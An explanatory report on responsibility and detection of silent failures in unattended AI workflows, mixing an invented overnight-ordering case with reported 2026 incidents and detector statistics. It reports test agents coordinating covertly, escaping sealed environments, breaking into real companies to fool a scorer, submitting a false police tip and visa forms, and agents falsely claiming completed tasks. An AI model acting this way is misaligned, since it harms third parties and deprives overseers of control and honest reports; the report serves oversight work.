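# Liability and diagnosis of failures in fully automated AI workflows

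## What is a fully automated AI workflow, and who stands behind it?

A fully automated AI workflow is a chain of AI and software steps that acts on the world without a person approving or reading the individual steps. A company might use one to order stock, answer customers, pay invoices or write software. When a workflow fails, people may see only the harm. Engineers then have to trace it back to the step that produced it. Who is responsible for the harm is a question for ethics, law and insurance, and it is harder to answer when the engineers cannot establish what happened.

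### Workflows, agents, steps and traces

Most of the AI models in these workflows are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to read and write text, including computer code. A model can only produce output unless it is given tools, which are software that lets it query a database, send an email or place an order. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and notes that there is no agreed definition. Lawyers tend to stress supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent as a system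 that pursues complex goals over time with only limited or intermittent human oversight. Under any of these definitions, a system that places orders by itself is an agent, while a chatbot that only tells a buyer what to order is at most a borderline case.

"Workflow" has a narrow meaning and a broad one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for programmers, uses the word only for systems in which predefined code sets the path that models and tools follow. It uses "agents" for systems in which the model directs its own process. In ordinary business use, a workflow is the whole chain from input to consequence, whatever mix of fixed code and agents it contains. The broad meaning is better suited to questions of harm, since a loss can begin in a short script as well as in a language model.

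Some of the patterns in Anthropic's guide recur in almost every workflow of this kind. In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the previous one, and the programmer can add automatic checks between calls. In another pattern, one model produces an answer and a second, the checker model, evaluates it. The guide also warns that errors can compound when a system runs autonomously. A wrong value early in a chain affects every step after it, even though those later steps may work correctly.

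A step is one recorded action or output of one agent or program, such as a forecast, a database query or a sent email. A trace is the ordered record of the steps in a run, with their inputs and outputs. The trace is the best evidence of what happened in an unattended run, but not every company involved has it. Anthropic, which sells access to its models over the internet, sees the separate requests that customers' systems send and has no reliable way to join them into sessions. The company that trained the model may therefore have only fragments of a run, while the business that ran the workflow has the complete trace, if anyone kept one.

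### What is left for people to do

Researchers were grading levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment to the levels of driving automation on which regulation of self-driving cars is now based. Three levels are enough to work out who could have stopped a failure: a person approved each action, a person watched the system and could intervene, or a person set the goals and read the results later.

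When a person must approve each action before it takes effect, the arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", though people use the phrase loosely. The European Commission's expert group defined it in its 2019 ethics guidelines as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, according to *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin. Under that definition, a person must be able to intervene but need not review each decision. The guidelines also accepted that in many cases such control is neither possible nor desirable.

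Even when software requires a person's approval, that approval can be a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and that paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that researchers had mixed in with routine ones. Anthropic was arguing for replacing those prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in how the two compared. The check is now the default for many users, so another piece of software usually approves each of their agent's actions.

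A person who monitors a workflow can interrupt it but does not approve each action. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, calls this being "on the loop", meaning that the human can override the system but does not control it directly in real time. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, written for Australian government bodies, offers the same arrangement as a model for overseeing agents. People seem to move towards it with practice. In Anthropic's usage data, newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9% (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping). Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active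 monitoring, which is a fair reading for programmers sitting at their screens but would not apply to a job that runs overnight with nobody watching.

In the remaining role, a person sets the goals, writes the instructions, grants the permissions and perhaps sets a spending limit, then reads the results later. This is the only role people have while a fully automated workflow operates as designed. *Principles into Practice* uses a related term, "over the loop", for an operator who has strategic oversight but lacks granular control and may have too little information to know when to step in.

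Feng and colleagues instead define five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver approves only those actions that the agent cannot complete alone or that someone has marked as consequential. The observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Whether an observer is really watching depends on staffing as much as on design. If nobody is on shift to read the log and use the switch, the observer is just someone who reads the results later.

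Feng and colleagues' more important claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run continuously in the background without supervision. Somebody therefore chooses how much a person sees, whatever the agent's abilities or tools, and that choice can be criticised afterwards in a way that a model's internal workings cannot. Feng and colleagues have developers in mind, but the customer often has a say too. For example, an administrator at a company that uses Claude Code can set the permission mode for the whole organisation.

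Anthropic found that actions that were both unsupervised and irreversible were still uncommon in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points. These figures are rough because a Claude model classified each call separately and could not see any later human review. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on minimal ones (87%), which suggests that step-by-step approval becomes less common as the work gets longer.

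### Shapiro's levels and the dark factory

Programmers have gone furthest in removing the human reader, and they have a popular scale for it. The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro published *The Five Levels* in January 2026, based on the levels of driving automation that the US road safety agency issued in 2013. The scale has six levels because the count starts at zero, as the programmer Simon Willison points out in his summary of the post, also titled *The Five Levels*. The last column below compares the levels with the three human roles.

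| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Accepts suggestions or pastes in snippets | Approves each action |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over small tasks and reviews all the output | Approves each action |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the model and reviews every line | Approves each action |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time while AI writes most of it | Approves each change |
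| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans; agents do the work | Sets goals, reads results later |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Designs the system that turns specifications into software | Sets goals, reads results later |

None of the five levels has a person simply watching the AI work. At level 3 the person reads every change, and at level 4 they are away. Phoenix's *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence* describes level 4 as writing the specifications, leaving for 12 hours and then checking whether the tests pass. Shapiro describes the process at level 5 as "a black box that turns specs into software". Willison spoke to one small team that works this way. Nobody on the team ever looks at the code, and they spend their time designing ways for the system to demonstrate that its products work.

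The term "dark factory" comes from factories that run unlit because no one works on the floor. *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) defines the software version as one that ships code no human has read and only other machines have verified. Osmani argues that engineers should move to an "outer loop", where they decide whether a solution is the right one, approve it and carry the consequences of being wrong. In a dark factory, they no longer approve individual changes, but someone still carries the consequences.

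Shapiro's scale describes how people make software, and it fits other work imperfectly. A programmer who distrusts code produced overnight can often read it before any customer runs it, but a workflow that sends payments or purchase orders may leave no time to review them first.

### An invented example: the overnight order

In this invented case, a wholesaler runs an ordering workflow each night with no staff present. The wholesaler needs 600 units of an item, which the supplier sells in boxes of 12 at €40 a box. The correct order is 50 boxes, for €2,000.

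1. A forecasting step outputs 600, the number of items needed.
2. A reading step takes the pack size from the supplier's price list. The supplier has changed the list, and the step records a pack size of 1 where it should record 12.
3. An ordering agent uses that record to work out the number of boxes, and orders 600 instead of 50.
4. A checker model compares the order with the recorded pack size, finds that they agree, and approves it.
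5. The workflow sends the order, which nobody can then cancel.

The wholesaler now owes €24,000, which is €22,000 more than it should. No step has raised an error, and the run looks successful. Engineers call this a silent failure. Nobody notices, and the same failure happens on each of the next five nights, bringing the total excess to €132,000 and 3,300 unwanted boxes.

This setting is realistic. Gardhouse and colleagues open their article with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices. The machine lost money within a month, though the sums involved were trivial.

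"Failure", "fault" and "cause" mean different things, though people discussing a case like the wholesaler's often use them interchangeably. The failure is the wrong outcome, here an order for 600 boxes. A fault is something wrong inside the system, such as the recorded pack size of 1. A fault need not produce a failure. The same wrong number could sit in the database for a year if nobody ordered the item. The cause is whatever brought the failure about, and people usually look for it by asking what change would have made the order come out right. A correct reading of the price list would have done so, as would a checker that consulted the supplier's list instead of the workflow's own record. A spending limit might also have blocked the order, although people will disagree about whether the absence of a safeguard counts as a cause.

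Finding that the reading step caused the loss doesn't settle who should answer for it, because a step in a workflow can't deserve blame or owe compensation. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, which normally depends on what that person knew or should have known and what they could control. Legal liability is an obligation to pay, or to answer in some other way, under the law or a contract. Liability doesn't always follow blame. Under strict liability a company owes compensation however careful it was, and a well-drafted contract may free a careless company from having to pay.

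### The four parties

Three kinds of organisation stand behind the workflow. The model developer trained the AI model, the vendor sells a product or service built on it, and the deployer puts the workflow to use and sets its permissions. An injured third party is someone harmed by the workflow who had no part in building or running it. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar division in the European Union's AI Act, which allocates duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. They argue that agents widen the gaps in what each knows about the others' work, and they call the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands.

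Suppose the wholesaler bought its ordering software from a vendor that built it on another company's language model. The wholesaler is then the deployer and also the first to lose money. A shop, for example, would be a third party if its delivery failed because surplus boxes filled the warehouse. The supplier fits none of the four descriptions well. Its new price list came just before the misreading, and it collects €24,000 for each night's order.

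One company can hold more than one position. Anthropic is both model developer and vendor when it sells Claude Code, and a wholesaler with its own programmers could assemble the workflow itself and have no vendor to complain to. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* places the security company StrongDM's software factory at Shapiro's level 5. It lists much the same candidates for responsibility when code that no human has seen fails: the engineers who designed the system, the AI provider whose model wrote the code, and the company that sold the product.

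After the sixth night, the wholesaler has 3,300 boxes it did not want and six orders it cannot cancel. It needs to know which step failed and who pays.

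## What has happened when such workflows failed?

The wholesaler is invented, but several real workflows failed in 2026 without the people responsible for them knowing. The best-documented ones were tests that AI companies ran on their own models. These companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, far more than their staff could read, so a test can also be a fully automated workflow. The consequences of a test are supposed to stay inside it, but in the cases below they reached other organisations.

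In the test runs, unlike in the wholesaler's workflow, the company that trained the model also built and ran the workflow, so it was both model developer and deployer. It held records that an ordinary business would share with its suppliers, and it had expert staff to read them. Even so, the failures went undetected for between nine days and several months.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents were to attempt the test's 898 tasks in an environment cut off from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of the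 company's models, and the agents rarely gave up.

Agents that should have worked separately began leaving each other messages on an internal file service. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

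At OpenAI's request, two outside groups studied the agents' transcripts: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood, reports that they counted about 1,200 agents using the message board between 7 and 13 July, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's own report contains no such figure, but the company called METR's number accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

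The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to find the answers to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks and wanted to trick the scorer into accepting them. OpenAI says its own version of the scorer did not include the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

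OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem at least three times before the intrusion. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board, and also saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the file service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

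The third occasion was an outage late on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded the file service. The next day, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it, which also happened to wipe the message board. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

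The intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July without OpenAI's knowledge. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected, largely by using its own AI, a break-in by "an autonomous AI agent system". The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another OpenAI alert flagged unusual account activity. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run, but saw no connection with Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. It also said it had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

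Some of OpenAI's employees had therefore known about the message board for almost two months, since one team had seen it in May and the responders had identified it in June. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. It explains this mostly in organisational terms, saying that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety incident or security incident and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. The type of test may also have made the problem harder to recognise, because network scanning by an agent in a hacking test could easily look like the test working as planned.

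This account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood reviewed only 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI set, so their findings do not cover the decisions of May and June. More may emerge from official inquiries, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI shut down the evaluation on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. It now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. That rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June.

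OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the incident is a weak test of how well the system would detect something new. Moreover, people did receive the June alert, and they let the run continue.

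### Three break-ins in Anthropic's old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests, in which a model attacks a fictional target. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest was in April, and Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

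In one of the three cases, a research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). During part of the run, the model apparently recognised that it was in an account unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack there. Nobody at Anthropic knew about this until the review.

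Spot checks would probably have missed all three incidents. If each was confined to a single run, someone who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 3% chance of finding any of them. Anthropic found them by searching every run for a particular sign, which it knew to look for because another company had just had the same problem. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests.

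### A false murder tip and 20 visa applications

Anthropic's next set of failures included two that involved no break-in. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July, one of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can submit information about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. The model filled in the form as though it were someone who might know about one of the murders.

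Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The police had been unaware of the tip, which their website had marked as spam and which never reached the centre that would have vetted it. Once they knew what to look for, they found it in the site's records. They called the delay "unacceptable".

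A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that an Anthropic testing model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 more in August, all through the public form on the department's website. The department processed none of them because, according to Kahn (2026) in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, the agent had not filled in all the fields. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and reported them to the department on 8 October.

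Kahn attributes the tip and the applications to a single agent, and says Anthropic seems to have found them while reviewing its logs. ABC News treats the submission of forms to a government website as a separate incident. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not settle which account is right, because it leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request.

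Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in that report to "persistence", meaning that a model unable to complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI's agents behaved in much the same way. The explanation fits the murder tip less well, because the workflow's instructions were to invent a task for a random web page and perform it, and the model seems to have done so. If that is what happened, much of the fault lies in people's choice of a design that let an agent act on live websites nobody had checked.

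Anthropic shut down the testing process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It has also turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it is changing how it trains its models.

The company describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, which seems accurate for the tip and the applications. But its own precautions did little to limit that impact. Someone else's spam filter stopped the tip, and the applications failed because they had blank fields, which a more capable model might have filled in.

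### The disclosure order of October 2026

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that oversees the most advanced AI companies, issued a statement about incidents of this kind on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report. In the statement, which Curi and colleagues print in full, the Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy any harm, and work with the owners of the affected systems to prevent a repeat. It described the whole process as "not optional".

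In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls the order a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers. Kahn considers it the closest the administration had come to a mandate, since its earlier measures were voluntary, at least in name. Curi and colleagues note that the statement does not explain how the government would enforce the order or what the penalties would be.

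Even with penalties, the order could shorten only a small part of a delay like the one in Philadelphia. Anthropic did not know about the false tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before the police were called. A duty to disclose immediately would have shortened the other nine. Such a duty might encourage companies to search their logs more often, but it could also make them more reluctant to look.

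The order also targets the companies that develop models. A developer that sees only separate requests could not tell that the wholesaler's orders were wrong. The wholesaler would discover the problem, but the statement includes no request for such businesses to report anything.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Two other incidents from 2026 are less fully documented. In April, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. Such a deletion is hard to overlook because the programs that depend on the database stop working. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

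Nearly all of these cases involve a break-in, a deletion or a government agency, which reflects how incidents become public more than how workflows usually fail. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases and scores each for overreach and deception. It includes only cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. The wholesaler's agent would not qualify, because it tried to order the right quantity but worked from a wrong number.

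Some failures are ordinary business losses. Claude ran an office vending machine at a loss, but this was an experiment, and its owners had good reason to publish the result. Older software has caused much larger losses, such as the faulty trading program that cost the American firm Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012. When a company's AI workflow orders too much stock, there is no outside victim to complain and no regulator asking for a report. The company may write off the loss, perhaps without learning that an AI step was responsible.

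The published cases are a poor guide to how often workflows fail or what a typical failure costs. They probably also understate how long failures stay hidden, because they leave out failures that nobody has found yet. There is some bias in the other direction. Visa applications can sit unread on a government server for months, but 3,300 unwanted boxes take up space, and a warehouse worker may ask about them well before anybody opens a log.

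### How the cases compare

The table covers the four cases with the fullest records. The delay is measured from the first known harm, or the first false submission, to when the operator knew its own agents were responsible.

| Case | Purpose of the workflow | Who noticed first | Delay | How it was traced | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Measure hacking ability | Hugging Face | 9 days | The two companies compared records | Stopped the test and the research model |
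| Anthropic: three break-ins | Measure hacking ability | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the oldest | Review of 141,000 runs | Published its findings |
| Anthropic: murder tip | Invent and perform tasks on web pages | Anthropic | 72 days | Internal review, then the police website's records | Ended the process; cut internet access in internal tests |
| Anthropic: visa applications | Testing a model | Anthropic | 4 to 5 months for the oldest | Internal review, apparently of logs | Cut internet access in internal tests |

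No operator in these cases recognised the harm while it was happening. The delay was shortest in OpenAI's case, where the victim was able to detect the intrusion and willing to announce it. Where no victim complained, the failure went undetected until Anthropic checked for it.

The companies already had the evidence in their files, so missing records do not explain the delays. Once somebody examined the evidence, they quickly linked it to the outside harm, but working out why the agents had acted as they did took longer. OpenAI connected its alert of 19 July to Hugging Face within a day, then took another five weeks to publish its explanation.

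## How is a failure noticed when no one is watching?

Staff cannot read every run of a large workflow, so a company needs software that picks out the few a person should look at. This software is hard to build because a failed run often looks just like a successful one.

### Why agents fail silently

An ordinary program usually stops with an error when it reaches something it cannot do, such as reading a word as a number, and monitoring software can then alert someone. A language model accepts almost any text and produces fluent text, so a wrong value seldom stops it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that a bad decision early in a run may have no visible effect until many steps later.

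Ordinary programs can be silently wrong too. A short script would use a pack size of 1 just as an agent would. But programmers can usually write down the right output for a given input and test the script against it. An agent may give several acceptable answers to the same request, which makes it much harder to write a test that fails only when something is wrong.

The outside services that agents rely on can also hide errors. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four versions of a query to one vendor's data service, filtering by job level and company size. With the size written as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 results. With a hyphen instead of the comma, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size given, so it had evidently ignored the filter. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", it returned no results. All four replies had the standard success code. An agent that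 used the hyphen would continue with a list nearly six times as long as it should be.

Sometimes a model turns an error into a plausible story. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system over eight weeks. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page among the material for a news digest. The model that read it wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to its user as routine news. (This was before the real break-in at Hugging Face.)

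Wu's system had 4,286 automated tests, which kept passing during most of the incidents. The incidents stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70% were discovered because a person read the output and noticed a problem. The figures cover a single system and only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, so they don't measure how common such failures are. They do suggest that detection depends heavily on a human reader, which a fully automated workflow lacks.

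Agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had done the task. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 36% of those failures, the agent told the customer that it had completed an action, such as a refund, when it had not. The share varied from 13% to 79% between model families. It was highest for a model that reasons at length before answering, because that model tended to reason that the action must have worked rather than check.

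### Fixed rules and limits

A fixed rule is a condition that ordinary code tests in the same way every time, such as a maximum price or a list of approved suppliers. A limit of €5,000 per order would have blocked the wholesaler's €24,000 order on the first night. Fixed rules need few resources, and good ones rarely raise false alarms. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which compared several ways of checking agents' runs, found that fixed rules flagged none of the runs without a fault.

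A rule catches only the failures its author foresaw. If the reading step had recorded a pack size of 6 instead of 1, the agent would have ordered 100 boxes for €4,000, twice the right amount but within the limit. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the system's rules had prevented none of them, although new rules written afterwards would stop 87% from happening again. The figure of zero is partly due to reviewing only incidents, since a failure that a rule had prevented would never have become one.

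Rules can fail silently as well. Wu found 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months. Wu now tests each safeguard by deliberately breaking what it protects and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

A rule also has to stop the run, because an agent may disregard a warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found in experiments that agents warned about a suspect figure still reported it in 64% of runs. The paper proposes SilentGuard, a system in which the code around the agent tests every tool result, rechecks any that fail and determines what happens next. When a quarter of cases had faults, 3.3% of SilentGuard's answers were wrong, compared with about 25% for an agent with no guard.

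SilentGuard achieved this by declining to answer a third of the tasks. For the wholesaler, that would mean no order on some nights and perhaps some empty shelves. This is usually better than 550 surplus boxes, as long as someone reads the message in the morning.

### Reconciliation with an outside fact

Reconciliation means comparing the workflow's records with something the workflow did not produce, such as a stock count, a bank balance or a customer's complaint. It can catch errors that nobody foresaw, because it checks the result rather than looking for specific faults.

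Its main weakness is timing. A stock count would have exposed the wholesaler's error only when the boxes arrived, and the bank balance only when the supplier took payment. To catch the error on the first night, the workflow would have had to get the number of items in 600 boxes from the supplier before placing the order. That number, 7,200, is 12 times the forecast. The check must also be separate from the ordering process. If the same code read the price list for both, both would use the wrong pack size of 1, and the numbers would agree.

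Advani's conversations offer some evidence that outside checks work. In the airline and retail settings, where only the agent could change the records, false claims of success made up almost half of all failures. In the telecoms setting, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they made up 3%. Advani treats the customer's ability to check as a hypothesis for the difference, because only one setting allowed it and that setting differed from the others in other ways too.

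### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares current figures with past ones and alerts someone when the difference is too large to be ordinary variation. Suppose the wholesaler usually orders about 50 boxes, and the alarm goes off when an order is more than three standard deviations (a measure of how widely orders usually vary) from the average of the previous 30 nights. An order for 600 boxes would set it off on the first night.

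If nobody responded, by the fifth night the previous 30 orders would include four wrong ones for 600 boxes, raising the average to 123 and the standard deviation to about 187. A fifth order for 600 would then be only about 2.5 standard deviations above average, too few to trigger the alarm.

Drift alarms also miss errors that grow slowly, and errors that were there from the start and so look normal. They go off for real changes too, such as a rush before Christmas, so someone who knows the business has to tell these changes from errors.

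### Checker models

A checker model, which engineers often call an "LLM judge", can read a whole trace and judge things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a reply answered the question. The wholesaler's checker received only the wrong pack size, so even a perfect model would have approved the order. If it had also received the supplier's price list, it might have caught the error on the first night.

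Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tested a checker model on an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, a setting close to the wholesaler's. Human reviewers read a batch of generated conversations and found nine recurring problems, but the checker had caught only two of them. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed. It was best at catching errors visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, and worst at catching errors that depended on how messages related to each other, such as losing track of what was in the cart or whether the customer had confirmed.

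Much of this happened because the company had never connected its checker model, which often worked, to the software that decided whether a conversation had passed. In a set of 220 conversations, the checker wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. The software failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule.

Advani tested five checker models with several kinds of instructions. Each was scored on the probability that it would rate a random failed conversation as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect checker would score 1. None scored above 0.65, even though the checkers had all the connections they needed. Giving them the full task specification did not help. The checkers tended to accept confident closing statements, such as "your refund has been processed", whether or not they were true.

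A much simpler statistical program, which looked at the words and short phrases in a conversation, scored about 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of conversations, the program found 72% of the false claims of success and the best checker model found 13%.

The checkers in that test were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. The simpler program's score fell to 0.73 when Advani trained it on conversations by 2024 models and tested it on conversations by newer ones. A company that relied on such a program would have to retrain it whenever the model behind its workflow changed, and the company might not control when the model changes.

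### How many alarms are real?

A detector can catch most failures and still be of little use, because failures are rare. Suppose a workflow has ten steps, each correct 99.95% of the time. If errors are independent and any error spoils the run, a run succeeds with probability 0.9995^10, or about 99.5%, so roughly 50 runs in 10,000 fail.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 runs fail, and a detector catches 90% of failed runs but wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It would catch 45 of the 50 failures and also flag 199 of the 9,950 good runs. Only 45 of the 244 alarms, or 18%, would be real.

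This is a heavy load for a small team whose members take turns on call. If the company does 10,000 runs a week and each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, checking them takes 61 hours a week, about 50 of which are spent on runs with nothing wrong. Because four in five alarms are false, people will be tempted to dismiss them after a quick look, and will usually be right to. They may then dismiss real ones too, as OpenAI's responders did in June when they let a test run continue.

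The team would gain much more from fewer false alarms than from a higher catch rate, as the table shows for 10,000 runs with 50 failures.

| Failures caught | Good runs flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 98% | 2% | 49 | 199 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 45 | 20 | 69% |

Published results can look better than a company should expect, because researchers usually test detectors on data with many failures. In Advani's comparison, about 7% of conversations contained a false claim of success, and when the statistical program flagged 10% of conversations, half of its alarms were real. If only 0.5% of runs failed, the same program would raise about 36 true alarms and 535 false ones in 10,000 runs, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

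False-alarm rates also differ widely between checkers. In *trajectory-judge*, a checker model that saw only the outcome of each run wrongly flagged 33% of the good runs. A model that examined the steps flagged none of the good runs, but a smaller model that also examined the steps flagged all of them. A company therefore has to measure its own checker's false-alarm rate on its own runs, which requires people to read at least a sample of them.

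### Why a second checker helps less than expected

An obvious way to catch more failures is to add a second checker. If each checker misses 10% of failures and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of failures will get past both (0.1 × 0.1).

Two checkers may miss a failure for the same reason. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to account for this in backup equipment, such as two pumps on one power supply. Beta is the share of each component's failures that have a common cause. If each checker misses 10% of failures and 30% of those misses have a common cause, then both miss 3% of failures for that reason. Each also misses another 7% independently, and these misses coincide in 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%, of cases. Together, the checkers miss about 3.5% of failures, compared with 1% if they were fully independent. A third checker that shared the same weakness would hardly help,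 since all three would still miss the shared 3%.

A second checker also adds false alarms. If the company investigates whenever either checker flags a problem, false alarms in the example above rise from 199 to as many as 394, and only 11% of alarms are real. If it investigates only when both do, it gets far fewer false alarms but misses about eight failures instead of five.

The 30% is an illustration, but researchers have found strong overlap between real models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine checker models carried about as much information as two independent ones. The panel's majority verdict was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the checkers were independent.

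Buying the second checker from another company helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers. But it also found more overlap among the more accurate models, so two of the best may be less independent than a buyer expects. Using a different type of model doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of specialised models built for making decisions.

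A company that knows which of its checkers tend to err together can give those checkers less weight. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), this weighting outperformed a simple majority vote.

Software can sometimes detect shared errors by looking for contradictions between answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) takes this approach, but notes that the method fails when the shared errors are consistent with one another. The wholesaler's error was of this kind, and any number of extra checkers would have approved the order if they had consulted the same record. A second checker is more useful when it has different evidence, even if it uses the same model as the first.

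### How early can a detector catch a failure?

A detector that recognises a failing run halfway through could stop it before it does harm. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving detectors the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a run's trace, and then all of it. The detectors looked at the pattern of steps and how they depended on one another, and none used a language model to read the content. The paper took a score of 0.70, on the same scale that Advani used, as the minimum for a useful warning.

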